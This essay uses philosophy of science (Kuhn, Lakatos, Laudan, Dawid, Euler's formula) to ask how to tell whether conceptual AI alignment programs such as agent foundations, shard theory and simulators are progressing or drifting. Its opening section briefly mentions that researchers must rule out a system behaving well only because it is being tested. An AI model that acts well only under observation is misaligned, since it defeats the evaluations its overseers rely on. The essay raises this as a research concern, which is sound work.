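# How to tell whether conceptual AI alignment research is progressing or drifting

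## What are these research programs, and why is their field called pre-paradigmatic?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that their developers or users intend. It is one part of AI safety, which also includes company practice and government standards. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls alignment an "evidence-of-absence problem". Benchmarks show that a system can do something, but alignment researchers have to show that it will not do certain things, even when hostile users push it or conditions change. They also have to rule out that it behaves well only because someone is testing it. Many alignment researchers run experiments in which they train a model, try to provoke bad behavior and count how often they succeed. Others think such experiments will mislead until someone has worked out what a goal, an agent or a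 concept is, precisely enough to check for one in a machine.

The best-known attempts at this conceptual work are agent foundations, natural abstractions, shard theory and simulators. Each is a research program, meaning a series of theories that share core assumptions and a way of working. Each has run for years without agreed standards of success. People in the field often call it "pre-paradigmatic", a term from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn.

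### Science before its first paradigm

For Kuhn, a paradigm begins with a solution so impressive that researchers leave rival approaches to follow it, and incomplete enough to give them more problems to work on. They can then take the foundations for granted and work on puzzles, which Kuhn called normal science. In *The Route to Normal Science* (1962), Kuhn used optics to illustrate the period before a field has a paradigm. Until Newton, one school held that light was particles coming off bodies, another that it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and another that the medium interacted with something the eye sent out. Each school built its case on the optical effects that its own theory explained best. When other effects came up, its members patched the theory or left the problem for later. There were no standard methods that everyone had to use or phenomena that everyone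 had to explain, so each author started again from the foundations and wrote as much against the other schools as about light.

Electrical research in the early eighteenth century shows how a pre-paradigmatic period can end. Some experimenters took attraction as fundamental, explained repulsion as a mechanical rebound, and postponed the study of conduction. Others treated attraction and repulsion as equally fundamental. A third group thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, and had trouble explaining many cases of attraction and repulsion. Several of them tried to bottle the fluid, which led in the 1740s to the Leyden jar, a device that stores charge. Benjamin Franklin's theory could explain how the jar worked, and according to Kuhn, this did more than any other argument to win the profession over, although the theory still could not explain why two negatively charged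 bodies repel each other.

Progress before a paradigm is possible but slow because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, each school spends much of its energy disputing fundamentals with the others. The breakthrough that ends the dispute also becomes the shared standard by which researchers judge later solutions. Until then they have no such standard, and this is the part of Kuhn's picture that bears most directly on alignment.

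### The four programs

Agent foundations, the oldest of these programs, developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argued that since little was known about the design of future systems, researchers should build the basic theory most likely to be useful in engineering them. Researchers in the program study what it would mean for a machine to reason and choose reliably when it is part of the world it reasons about. Their topics include decision theory (what it is rational to choose), logical uncertainty (what probability to give a mathematical statement that one has neither proved nor refuted) and Vingean reflection (how an agent can trust a successor more capable than itself).

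The natural abstractions program aims to find out whether very different minds, human and artificial, will arrive at the same concepts. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agency and alignment, proposed testing this idea in April 2021. The hypothesis is that only a small part of the information in a system matters far away from it, much as temperature and pressure summarize the motion of many molecules. These summaries would be the concepts that people use and other minds would learn. *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) describes the ultimate goal as an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that could find the abstractions in any environment and write them down in a standard format.

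In 2022, the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope set out shard theory in a series of online essays. They wanted to explain how a history of rewards turns into values, first in people and then in trained machines. They argue that training normally produces many "shards" rather than a single drive to get reward. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active only in certain situations. For example, a fondness for cake affects someone's choices in a bakery but has almost no effect in a library.

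The simulators account also dates from 2022, when a writer using the pseudonym janus proposed it in *Simulators*, an essay on what kind of thing a language model is. It describes a model trained to predict text as a simulator, and the characters the model produces as simulacra. A question about what "the AI" wants may then have one answer for the character and another, or none, for the model.

These programs resemble Kuhn's schools in that each starts from the cases its own ideas handle best: idealized reasoners for agent foundations, physical systems with simple summaries for natural abstractions, reward histories for shard theory, and text prediction for simulators. But the optical schools gave incompatible answers to the same question, what light is, while the four alignment programs mostly ask different questions. All four could be right, or all wrong. If one succeeded, researchers would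 not automatically abandon the others, so the field may not settle on a single school in the way Kuhn described for electricity.

### The dispute over the label

Many people who call the field "pre-paradigmatic" mean it as a plain description. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*, a note from a group that works on agent foundations, defines the term as the lack of generally agreed concepts, theories and methods. The group adds that researchers do agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems for which they want a paradigm, and that this is why so many of its own research problems are requests for a definition. Nobody can yet evaluate a new account of agency the way trained readers evaluate results in computational complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. Those readers can check a new lower bound and judge roughly how important it is without knowing who wrote it.

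Standards are loose in experimental alignment research too. Navaie coded ten papers on subjects such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and mechanistic interpretability (the study of the internal workings of neural networks). None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. This evidence is limited, since it comes from ten papers and a single coder, and the confidence interval for the true rate of such citations extends to about 28 percent. Still, it would be hard to blame the field's weak habits of checking on conceptual research alone.

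The alignment researcher Thomas Kwa objects to what people infer from the label. Wentworth had advised that researchers in a field without shared frames must put a lot of effort into explaining their own frames, tools and strategy, because this spreads ideas and eventually creates a paradigm. Kwa thinks this gets Kuhn backwards, because a paradigm wins by solving a few problems that practitioners in general, including those in rival camps, already consider acute. He concludes that researchers should find out which problems the other camps consider important and attack those with their own frames. The Leyden jar fits this reading well, since Franklin persuaded other electricians by explaining a device that puzzled them all.

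The same story also partly supports Wentworth's side. The jar existed only because one school had pursued its fluid idea on its own terms for some time, and Kwa grants that researchers need to develop their frames before they can solve anything with them. Conceptual work faces a further difficulty because the shared problem may itself be a confusion. The Church–Turing thesis, which identified the intuitive idea of a mechanical procedure with a precise mathematical one, cleared up such a confusion for nearly everyone at once. That sort of success seems to be rare, so a program that counts on it is taking a bigger gamble than one that can show a concrete result like the jar.

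A different objection is that Kuhn wrote about sciences that aim at discovery, while alignment aims at a product, an AI system that does what people intend. Researchers may agree well enough on that goal and be confused only about how to reach it. Kuhn gives this some support. He tied the rise of journals and professional societies to a field's first paradigm, but made an exception for medicine, technology and law, which exist to meet an outside social need. The exception is narrow, and agreeing on the goal helps less than it seems to. Researchers who want to align a system far more capable than any person cannot yet observe the outcome the way doctors can see whether a patient recovers, and they disagree about how much they can learn about it from today's systems.

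Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, rejects the label for a neighboring field. He argues that mechanistic interpretability took nearly all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older study of networks of simple units. For example, researchers switch off part of a network to see what changes, just as neuroscientists cool or burn a patch of brain. Sharkey therefore thinks the field has a paradigm, though not a very good one. He concedes that interpretability could well count as pre-paradigmatic if one takes machine learning as its parent field instead.

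His distinction also applies to agent foundations, which borrows from logic, probability and decision theory. Its researchers know what a valid proof is, but they have no agreed way to tell whether a theorem is relevant to alignment. Calling the whole field "pre-paradigmatic" obscures how narrow that gap is.

Calling a field pre-paradigmatic can also hurt its reputation. An outsider may reasonably expect a field that has not settled what good work is to throw away most of its present output, and one skeptical guess puts that share above 80 percent for alignment. Some people who value the conceptual programs dislike the word because it suggests researchers sitting around confused for years. Kuhn's own judgment was mixed. He insisted that the early opticians were scientists and that Newton drew on their concepts and techniques, but he thought the net result of their activity could look like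 "something less than science".

The prefix in "pre-paradigmatic" is also a problem, because it suggests that a paradigm is coming. Kuhn, however, took most of his examples from fields that eventually reached one. He found it surprising that early disagreements ever disappear, and he left open which parts of social science had acquired paradigms. A program that has gone ten years without agreed standards might be like optics before Newton, or it might never become a science. The label fits both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them.

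### What drift means

The worry behind the dispute is drift. The field has no standard definition of the word, but a workable one is continued output and shifting aims without more problems solved, sharper concepts or confirmed predictions. This is close to what the philosopher Imre Lakatos called degeneration, but broader, because it can apply to a program that has not yet made any predictions. For example, a group might set out to find an algorithm for measuring concepts, write two years later about the nature of boundaries, and two years after that write about something else, each time with new vocabulary and no explanation of what happened to the algorithm. If none of those essays settles anything or makes an idea easier to use, the group is drifting, even if the discussion is lively.

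Drift differs from both a halt and a reasoned change of direction. A program that stops publishing may have run out of money or finished its work, and its theorems stay proved. MIRI provides a fairly clean example of a reasoned change. In July 2016 the institute announced a second agenda, on systems built with machine learning, and MIRI's *New paper* (2016) stated that the staff would split their time about equally between the new agenda and the old one. The institute also retitled the older agenda "Agent Foundations" to distinguish the two, according to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Anyone could still compare the later work with the original list of problems.

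MIRI also reported substantial progress on the old agenda at the time, but that report is weak evidence because it comes from the institute itself. A public announcement does not rule out drift either, since a program can announce one new direction after another and finish nothing. But a dated statement of what is changing gives outsiders a record to check the work against, so they can judge whether the program is progressing or drifting. Quietly replacing the aims is worse because it removes that record.

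No one can diagnose drift from a single bad year, because the definition applies to a longer period, whose length is a matter of judgment. "Sharper concepts" is easier to claim than the definition's other signs of progress, and harder to verify.

### Learning, relevance and timing

Arguments about these programs often conflate three questions: whether the program is learning anything, whether its success would help alignment, and whether it will succeed in time to matter. The answers can differ. Some researchers compare agent foundations with the mathematics that grew into calculus and, much later, made it possible to compute the path of a rocket. That work produced real and relevant knowledge, but too slowly to help anyone who needed a rocket soon. A program could also learn something without helping alignment, for example by proving deep theorems about idealized agents that resemble no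 system anyone will build. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a review of Wentworth's program, separates two of the questions by criticizing the program's progress to date and its relevance to alignment in different sections.

The questions also require different evidence. Whether a program is learning depends on its own record. Relevance and timing depend partly on events elsewhere, and opinion about those has changed a lot. Transformer's 2026 news report *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes how David Dalrymple, a program director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress in alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organization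 Redwood Research, expects a good deal to break down once models far exceed human ability. The conceptual programs matter less than their founders supposed if Garriga-Alonso is right, but they may matter a great deal and have little time left if Greenblatt is.

People on both sides confuse whether the research is relevant with whether it is making progress. A defender who hears that agent foundations has solved little may reply that theory is the only hope, because experiments on present systems cannot settle how a superintelligence will behave. That claim is about relevance, and it could be correct even if the program had learned nothing since 2014. A critic who expects superhuman systems within a few years may dismiss a result because it comes too late, but its timing doesn't determine whether it is any good.

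## How do philosophers of science tell a progressing program from a degenerating one?

Philosophers of science have written much more about whether a research program is producing knowledge than about whether its results will be relevant or arrive in time. Much of that discussion starts from Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would prove it wrong. On his view, good scientists propose bold theories, try hard to refute them and drop the ones that fail. He condemned saving a refuted theory by adding an assumption for that purpose alone.

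Lakatos objected that this rule condemns much of the best science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) illustrates the point with Copernicus. If the Earth goes round the Sun, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones over the year. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, but the shift is so small that no telescope could detect it until 1838, long after astronomers had accepted that the Earth moves. If they had followed Popper's rule, they would have rejected a theory that was right about the Earth's motion.

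The rule fails because a theory yields predictions only when combined with other assumptions. To predict the position of Mars tonight from Newton's laws, an astronomer must add the masses and positions of the planets, the way air bends light, and much else. A theory T and auxiliary assumptions A₁ to Aₙ together imply an observation O. If O does not occur, at least one of T, A₁, …, Aₙ is false, but we cannot deduce which. Popper knew this and agreed that no disproof is conclusive. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, complained that one strand of Popper's thought treated a well-tested refutation as final anyway.

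### Lakatos's scheme

Lakatos proposed judging a series of theories instead of one theory at a time. The theories in a research program share a hard core of assumptions that researchers will not give up when a prediction fails. In Newtonian astronomy, these are the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. When a prediction fails, astronomers change something in the protective belt of auxiliary assumptions around the core, such as the number of planets or the accuracy of the instruments.

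Lakatos called the rule against blaming the core the program's "negative heuristic". The "positive heuristic" is a rough plan for developing the belt. Lakatos's example is Newton, who began with a single point-like planet orbiting a fixed Sun. That model broke his own third law, since the planet must also pull on the Sun, so he let both bodies revolve around their common center of gravity. He then added more planets, replaced the points with balls, made the balls spin and let the planets pull on one another. He made most of these changes to solve theoretical problems rather than because predictions had failed. Newton knew that his early models were false and roughly how he would replace them.

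So far the scheme would let anyone defend any core forever, so Lakatos put a condition on the changes. Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, calls a series of theories theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts some unexpected fact that its predecessor did not. The series is also empirically progressive if some of those predictions turn out to be true. A program is progressive if it meets both conditions, and otherwise it is degenerating. A logician can check the theoretical condition as soon as someone proposes the new theory, but checking the empirical one may take indefinitely long. Lakatos therefore required new predictions at every step but confirmations only intermittently.

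A program can degenerate because its members only redefine their terms to exclude counterexamples, or because their new predictions keep failing. Lakatos thought that Marxists' predictions had kept failing and that they then stopped making new ones. They had expected the first socialist revolution to happen in the most industrialized society, and they had expected no conflicts of interest between socialist countries. They explained both failures only after the fact.

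Lakatos also set a stricter condition in *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978). A program that predicts new facts still counts as degenerating if its members made those predictions by adding unconnected patches instead of following their positive heuristic, which is their plan for research. This condition is hard to apply because scientists seldom write the plan down, and Lakatos admitted that historians often work out what a program was only in hindsight. A dated list of problems like MIRI's makes the judgment easier.

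### Neptune and Mercury

By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from the path astronomers had calculated for it. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course. Le Verrier worked out where this planet would have to be. In September 1846 Johann Galle, at the Berlin Observatory, found Neptune within a degree of that position.

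In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun, and the pull of the known planets explains all of this movement except about 43 arcseconds per century, or roughly a hundredth of a degree. Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit, and astronomers searched for a planet they named Vulcan. Several people reported seeing it, but nobody could confirm the sightings. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall tried changing the law of gravitation so that the force would fall off very slightly faster with distance, which meant giving up part of the hard core. In 1915 Einstein showed that his general theory of relativity accounted for the missing 43 arcseconds without an extra planet.

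Le Verrier's two proposals both kept the core, changed the same part of the belt and gave other astronomers something to look for, so both were theoretically progressive. Astronomers learned only by searching that one of them, Neptune, was also empirically progressive. That a proposal rescues a theory is therefore not enough reason to dismiss it, since the Neptune proposal did the same.

Vulcan's absence did not make the whole Newtonian program degenerate either, because Vulcan was one failed fix in a program with many successes. Astronomers kept Newton's theory for more than half a century after Le Verrier's report, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos thought they were right to, even though the theory turned out to be wrong. For Lakatos, a theory is falsified only when a better one appears. The better theory has to explain what the old one explained and predict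 facts that the old one made improbable or ruled out, and some of those predictions have to come true.

This makes the scheme awkward to apply to conceptual alignment research, where programs have few direct rivals. It is also unclear how firmly Lakatos held to this advice. The encyclopedia entry interprets his remarks on Marxism as allowing people to abandon a badly degenerate program without a replacement. If this interpretation is right, a program with a poor record can't be defended on the grounds that it has no rival.

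### When a prediction counts as novel

The scheme depends on what counts as a novel prediction. Lakatos initially required that the predicted fact be unknown and that rival theories not predict it. Edmond Halley met this standard when he used Newton's mechanics to calculate a comet's return from a short stretch of its path.

By the same standard, Einstein got no credit for explaining the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, because astronomers had known about it for decades. Most physicists found that absurd. Elie Zahar, who worked with Lakatos, proposed an amendment that Lakatos accepted in his last paper. Under the amendment, a known fact can also count as novel if rival programs do not predict it and nobody devised the program's hard core to explain it. Einstein had built general relativity to solve other problems, so on Zahar's account Mercury's orbit counted in its favor.

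The history only partly supports Zahar. Einstein wrote to a friend in 1907 that he hoped a new theory of gravitation would explain Mercury's orbit, and in 1913 he and Michele Besso tested an earlier version of his theory against it and got the wrong answer. But general relativity contains no adjustable number that he could have set to produce 43 arcseconds. John Worrall, one of the editors of Lakatos's papers, later defended an account of novelty along these lines, in which it matters whether the theorist used the fact to fix some part of the theory, not whether the theorist knew of it or hoped to explain it.

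Some philosophers, including John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes, have denied that history affects evidence, because they thought the logical relation between a theory and a fact is the same whichever came first. Lakatos replied with the example of the phases of Venus. Copernicus's followers predicted them before anyone had seen them, while the followers of Tycho Brahe, whose model kept the Earth at rest, fitted them into their model afterward. There seems to be good reason to care about the order, since a theorist who already knows the answer can usually adjust the theory until it gives that answer, and someone who commits to a prediction first cannot.

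The two accounts also differ in how easy they are to check. Anyone with a dated document can verify that a prediction came before the observation. Verifying that a theorist did not use a known fact requires knowing how the theory was built, which often only the theorist knows. This matters for language models because many theories about them appear after the behavior they explain. Under the stricter account, such theories get no credit for that behavior. Under Zahar's, they get some if the behavior follows from assumptions the theorist made for other reasons, but critics may have to take the theorist's word about those reasons.

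### Counting solved problems

The philosopher Larry Laudan thought that Lakatos had tied progress too closely to prediction. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), he proposed that a program progresses when it solves more problems, whether or not it predicts anything new. He weighed the empirical problems a program solves against its anomalies and conceptual problems.

An empirical problem is anything about the world that seems to need explaining. For Laudan, an unsolved problem becomes an anomaly for a theory only when a rival theory has solved it, so Mercury's orbit became an anomaly for Newton's theory when Einstein explained it. Conceptual problems are faults in the theory itself, such as a contradiction or a vague central term, or conflicts with other beliefs that scientists have good reason to hold. Newton's critics raised one when they objected that his theory let gravity act across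 empty space without any mechanism. A theorist who removes a conceptual problem has made progress even if no experiment comes out differently.

Laudan's account suits conceptual research better than Lakatos's does, because under Laudan's, finding and repairing a contradiction in the usual idea of an agent counts as solving a problem. Measuring progress this way is hard, though, because two people can divide the same confusion into different numbers of problems, and one large problem may matter more than ten small ones. Laudan wanted to weight problems by importance, but researchers in a field without shared standards will disagree about the weights too.

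A program can also generate the problems it then solves. Lakatos made this charge against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who had set out to show how facts can partly confirm scientific theories. Carnap's attempts led to layers of subproblems, and because he solved some of them, his work looked busy and successful. But he ended up writing technical papers about drawing colored balls from an urn. Lakatos did not object to a program changing problems if the new ones were more interesting. He called the shift degenerating when they were less interesting, and in extreme cases researchers work only on difficulties they have created themselves.

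Carnap's program was not meant to predict observations, so the usual test did not apply to it, but Lakatos still thought it was degenerating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he had the idea of a degenerating philosophical program before that of a degenerating scientific one. His account of progress in mathematics is older still. Of all his ideas, that of a degenerating philosophical program is the closest to drift, but applying it depends heavily on taste. Most philosophers thought Carnap had won his long argument with Popper, and someone who found the urn problems deep would have seen steady progress in his program.

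Laudan's most useful idea for young programs is his distinction between accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, and pursuing it, which means working on it. He thought acceptance should depend on how well the theory has solved problems overall, and pursuit on how fast it is progressing. Galileo's mechanics had at first solved far fewer problems than Aristotle's, but it was solving them quickly, so a scientist could reasonably have worked on it before there was enough evidence to accept it.

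Critics and supporters of a program often fail to separate whether its claims should be accepted from whether it is worth pursuing. If agent foundations has established little, that is a reason not to accept its claims, but it may still be worth pursuing. Similarly, a promising start is no reason to believe a program's conclusions. A high rate of progress can also mislead, because any new program will seem to progress quickly while its members are solving the easy problems.

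### When to give up

None of these accounts specifies how long to wait. In his essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), edited by Lakatos and Musgrave, Paul Feyerabend argued that Lakatos's standards have no practical force without a time limit, because a program that looks degenerate today may be at the start of a long advance. But any limit would be arbitrary: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Lakatos had rejected Popper's rule because it would make scientists abandon good theories too early, and a time limit would have the same effect, though later.

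One of Lakatos's own examples supports Feyerabend. In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. But chlorine's measured weight was about 35.5 times hydrogen's. Prout's followers blamed impure samples and spent decades trying to purify them. One of them, Jean Stas, gave up and declared in 1860 that the idea had no foundation. Fifty years later, Ernest Rutherford's school found that atoms of one element can differ in mass while behaving identically in chemical reactions. Ordinary chlorine is a mixture of such atoms, and 35.5 is their average. A fifty-year limit would have ended Prout's program before this discovery.

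But the case for patience is weaker than it looks. Lakatos noted that the decisive step was a by-product of a distant program, not the work of the chemists who kept purifying their samples, so Prout's idea might have recovered just as well if those chemists had all stopped in 1860.

A more recent verdict proved wrong much sooner. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that the attempt to explain group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. The environmental program took the lead in 1987, when James Flynn reported large rises in scores from one generation to the next, which heredity could not explain.

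Lakatos answered Feyerabend by separating appraisal from advice. He held that it can be rational to stay with a degenerating program, even after a rival has overtaken it, just as it can be rational to play a risky game. But he said the program's members must not deceive themselves about the risk or deny its "poor public record". He wanted the scores of rival programs on display at all times, but left open the practical problem of how to keep such a score from year to year.

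Lakatos also said that journal editors should refuse most papers from people who stick to a degenerating program, and that research foundations should refuse them money. This is plainly advice, and it revives Feyerabend's objection, because a program is unlikely to recover if its researchers can't publish or get funding. Lakatos conceded that such decisions would be controversial and would need common sense, with the possibility of appeal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the dilemma as still unsolved.

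Feyerabend was right that the scheme contains no rule for when to quit a program, but it may not need one. A funder deciding whether to renew a grant has to weigh the program's record against its cost and the other uses of the money, which vary from case to case. An honest score of the record helps with that decision but doesn't settle it. If the funder declines to renew, that doesn't prove the program's ideas are wrong.

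### A modern case: neural networks as models of the brain

Scientists still use Lakatos to defend their fields. In *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) apply his scheme to the use of artificial neural networks as models of the brain. Critics had pointed out that these networks make mistakes no human would, and some concluded that they are poor models. Doerig and colleagues reply that such failures refute particular networks in the programme's belt but not its core.

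The program's explicitly stated core is that neural networks are the best way to understand how the brain computes and learns, provided that researchers specify each network's architecture, input data, objective and learning rule. The belt contains more specific claims, for example that a convolutional network, which looks for the same features everywhere in an image, is a good model of human vision.

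They then trace how the belt changed. In the early 2010s, researchers found that the activity of networks trained to classify photographs resembled activity in the visual areas of primate brains. Critics objected that tiny changes to an image could fool the networks, that training took huge numbers of labeled pictures, and that signals passing in only one direction could not reproduce the timing of the brain's responses. Researchers added feedback connections, and the networks then matched the timing better. They also trained networks without labels, and these resembled the brain about as well as the earlier ones.

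By themselves, these repairs are weak evidence of progress in Lakatos's sense. Each improved the fit to what critics had already pointed out, so it counts as progress only if it also led to a new prediction. The paper gives better evidence too. Researchers used networks to design images that made chosen neurons fire more strongly than natural images did. Bao and colleagues used a network to derive a map of object features, and found that it fitted cells in a region of the macaque visual system where nobody had identified a clear pattern of responses. In both cases, researchers used the network to make a prediction about the brain that they could then check.

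Doerig and colleagues conclude that their program is "highly progressive". They are judging their own field, and some of their defense protects the core without adding predictions. For instance, they answer the charge that networks cannot handle symbols partly by citing theorems that a network can in principle implement any symbolic system. If a network can imitate almost anything, it is hard to see what failure would count against the core.

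They also report that networks that do better on engineering tasks no longer predict the firing of neurons better, and that the match has been getting worse by a measure that accounts for the order of the brain's visual areas. They conclude that neuroscientists need to develop their own models instead of borrowing from engineers. They call most such difficulties "signposts", which point to useful work, rather than "roadblocks", which would show that the program is degenerating. But they do not say how long a difficulty can go unsolved before it counts as a roadblock, so Feyerabend's objection applies to them as much as to Lakatos.

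Still, the paper comes fairly close to the public record that Lakatos asked for. It sets out the core, failures, repairs and confirmed predictions in one place, so a critic who rejects the verdict can argue from the same list.

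## What can count as progress before a theory is testable?

Researchers who use neural networks as models of the brain can check a prediction against recordings from an animal. Researchers who are still working out what an agent or a concept is may go years without a comparable check. Pure mathematicians never get one, because no observation refutes a theorem, yet they regularly improve their concepts. Lakatos studied how they do this before he wrote about scientific research programs.

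### How a failed proof improves a concept

*Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) tells its story as a conversation in an imaginary classroom, with the real history in footnotes. The class discusses a formula that Leonhard Euler noticed in 1750. For a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, the formula is V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, and a square pyramid gives 5 − 8 + 5 = 2.

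The teacher offers a proof by the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy, which has three steps:

1. Imagine that the solid is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on a board. The edges may bend, but only the number of faces has changed, so it is enough to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
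3. Remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either a face and an edge, or a face, two edges and a vertex, and the total again stays the same. At the end one triangle remains, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

Each step depends on an assumption that the pupils can challenge. One pupil removes a triangle from the middle of the network. This removes a face but no edge, so the third step fails as stated. But the formula still holds for the cube, and the teacher can repair the proof by removing the triangles in a suitable order, starting from the outside. Lakatos calls this a local counterexample, because it refutes a step of the proof but not the formula.

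A cube with a cubic hollow inside does refute the formula. It has two complete cubic surfaces, so the count is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Simon Lhuilier published this counterexample about a year after Cauchy's proof. He got the idea from a friend's mineral collection, which contained crystals enclosed in other crystals.

A pupil called Delta replies that the hollow cube is not a polyhedron, because a polyhedron is a single surface and the hollow cube has two. Someone then joins two tetrahedra along an edge, which gives V − E + F = 3, and Delta adds a clause about how faces may meet. A square picture frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0, so he adds another about cross-sections. Lakatos calls this way of excluding counterexamples "monster-barring". An exasperated classmate suggests defining a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2, which would make the formula impossible to refute but worthless.

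The other response is to ask which step of the proof the hollow cube breaks. If you cut a face out of the outer cube, you have an open box with a separate closed cube inside it, and you cannot stretch both flat, so the first step fails. The class can now restrict the formula to "simple" polyhedra, meaning those you can stretch flat after removing a face.

Both responses exclude the hollow cube, so it is easy to miss the difference between them. Delta's clause protects the formula without explaining why it failed. The condition taken from the proof does explain this, and it also covers the picture frame, for which Delta needed a separate clause. It leads to a better question too, namely what the total is for solids that are not simple. Bağçe and Başkent (2009), in *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations*, give the general formula for a closed surface:

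V − E + F = 2 − 2g

Here g is the number of tunnels, and no face may have a hole. The picture frame has one tunnel, so its total is 0. The hollow cube has two surfaces without tunnels, each contributing 2, so its total is 4. The "monsters" are now ordinary cases of a wider result. Delta kept changing his definitions but learned nothing more about solids, which is very close to drift.

In practice the contrast is less clean. Bağçe and Başkent point out that people build in only those assumptions for which someone has already found a counterexample, so the second method is partly ad hoc as well. It can also restrict a theorem more than necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a cube with a square hole drilled through it, leaving two ring-shaped faces. This solid is not simple, but it still satisfies Euler's formula, since 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. And Delta's idea that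 a polyhedron is a surface later suited topologists very well. A changed definition could be progress or drift, and to tell which, we have to look at what people could do with it, which may take a while. The French mathematician Ernest de Jonquières was still barring monsters in 1890, nearly eighty years after Lhuilier's paper.

The method can work outside mathematics, provided that the argument has separate steps. Suppose someone defines an agent as any system that reliably reaches the same outcome, and argues that agents will therefore resist interference. A marble in a bowl reliably ends up at the bottom, but it doesn't resist interference. The argument assumed that a blocked system would find another route, and a marble stops at the first wall. The researcher could add that assumption to the definition instead of simply excluding marbles, which would give a narrower concept that others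 can try on a thermostat or a language model. If an essay has no identifiable steps, its critics can't find which assumption failed.

### Dawid's three arguments for trusting an untested theory

Physicists have a similar problem with string theory, which describes the basic constituents of matter as tiny vibrating strings. A direct test would need energies far beyond those of any particle accelerator, yet many physicists have trusted the theory for decades. Richard Dawid, a physicist turned philosopher, defended that trust in a 2013 book. Partly in response, the physicists George Ellis and Joe Silk objected that only a testable theory should count as science, as Quanta Magazine's *A Fight for the Soul of Science* (2015) reported.

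Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, restates his three arguments for having some confidence in a theory before it is tested. The first applies when scientists have searched hard for another theory that solves the same problem and found none. The second applies when a theory built to solve one problem unexpectedly explains others. The third applies when similar theories in the same field have tended to succeed once someone tested them.

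According to Dawid, each of the three is evidence that only a few possible theories fit what we already know, and if so, the theory in hand is more likely to be right. By "confirmation" he means only that an observation F raises the probability of a theory H (P(H | F) > P(H)), not that the theory has been established.

He also thinks that none of the arguments is strong alone. Let Y be the hypothesis that few alternatives exist, and U the hypothesis that scientists have not been clever or diligent enough to find them. After a failed search F, the odds between the two are:

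P(Y | F) / P(U | F) = [P(F | Y) / P(F | U)] × [P(Y) / P(U)]

Both hypotheses make a failed search likely, so the first ratio on the right is close to 1 and the search hardly changes the odds. A track record helps because, if theories without known rivals have usually passed their tests, a lack of cleverness cannot explain their success. Dawid therefore requires successful tests elsewhere in the field. His best example is the Higgs mechanism, which explains how elementary particles get their mass. Physicists trusted it almost unanimously before they found the Higgs boson in 2012.

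Critics have mostly attacked the claim that there are no alternatives. Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, objects that any theory lacks alternatives under suitable assumptions. String theorists call their theory "the only game in town", and supporters of its rival, loop quantum gravity, say the same of theirs. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) adds that physicists can create a lack of alternatives by choosing requirements that only one theory meets. It recommends developing more rival theories and using non-empirical criteria to challenge trust in a theory rather than to build it.

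Dawid himself has rejected such an argument. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid (2022) examined the case for modified Newtonian dynamics, which changes the laws of motion or gravity instead of adding unseen dark matter. Its defenders had ruled out rivals partly by demanding a kind of falsifiability that De Baerdemaeker and Dawid consider irrelevant to whether a theory is likely to be right.

Track records are also hard to use as evidence. *No alternative to proliferation* argues for using a success rate, which requires counting the theories that met the same criteria and failed. Even the successes may not qualify, because Dawid's argument needs theories that physicists endorsed before testing them. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) points out that Einstein was checking general relativity against Mercury's orbit while he built it. A record can also belong to a different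 version of the idea. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) raises this objection to "naturalness", the expectation that a theory should not need finely tuned constants, and finds that past successes support only the part of the idea that was already well grounded.

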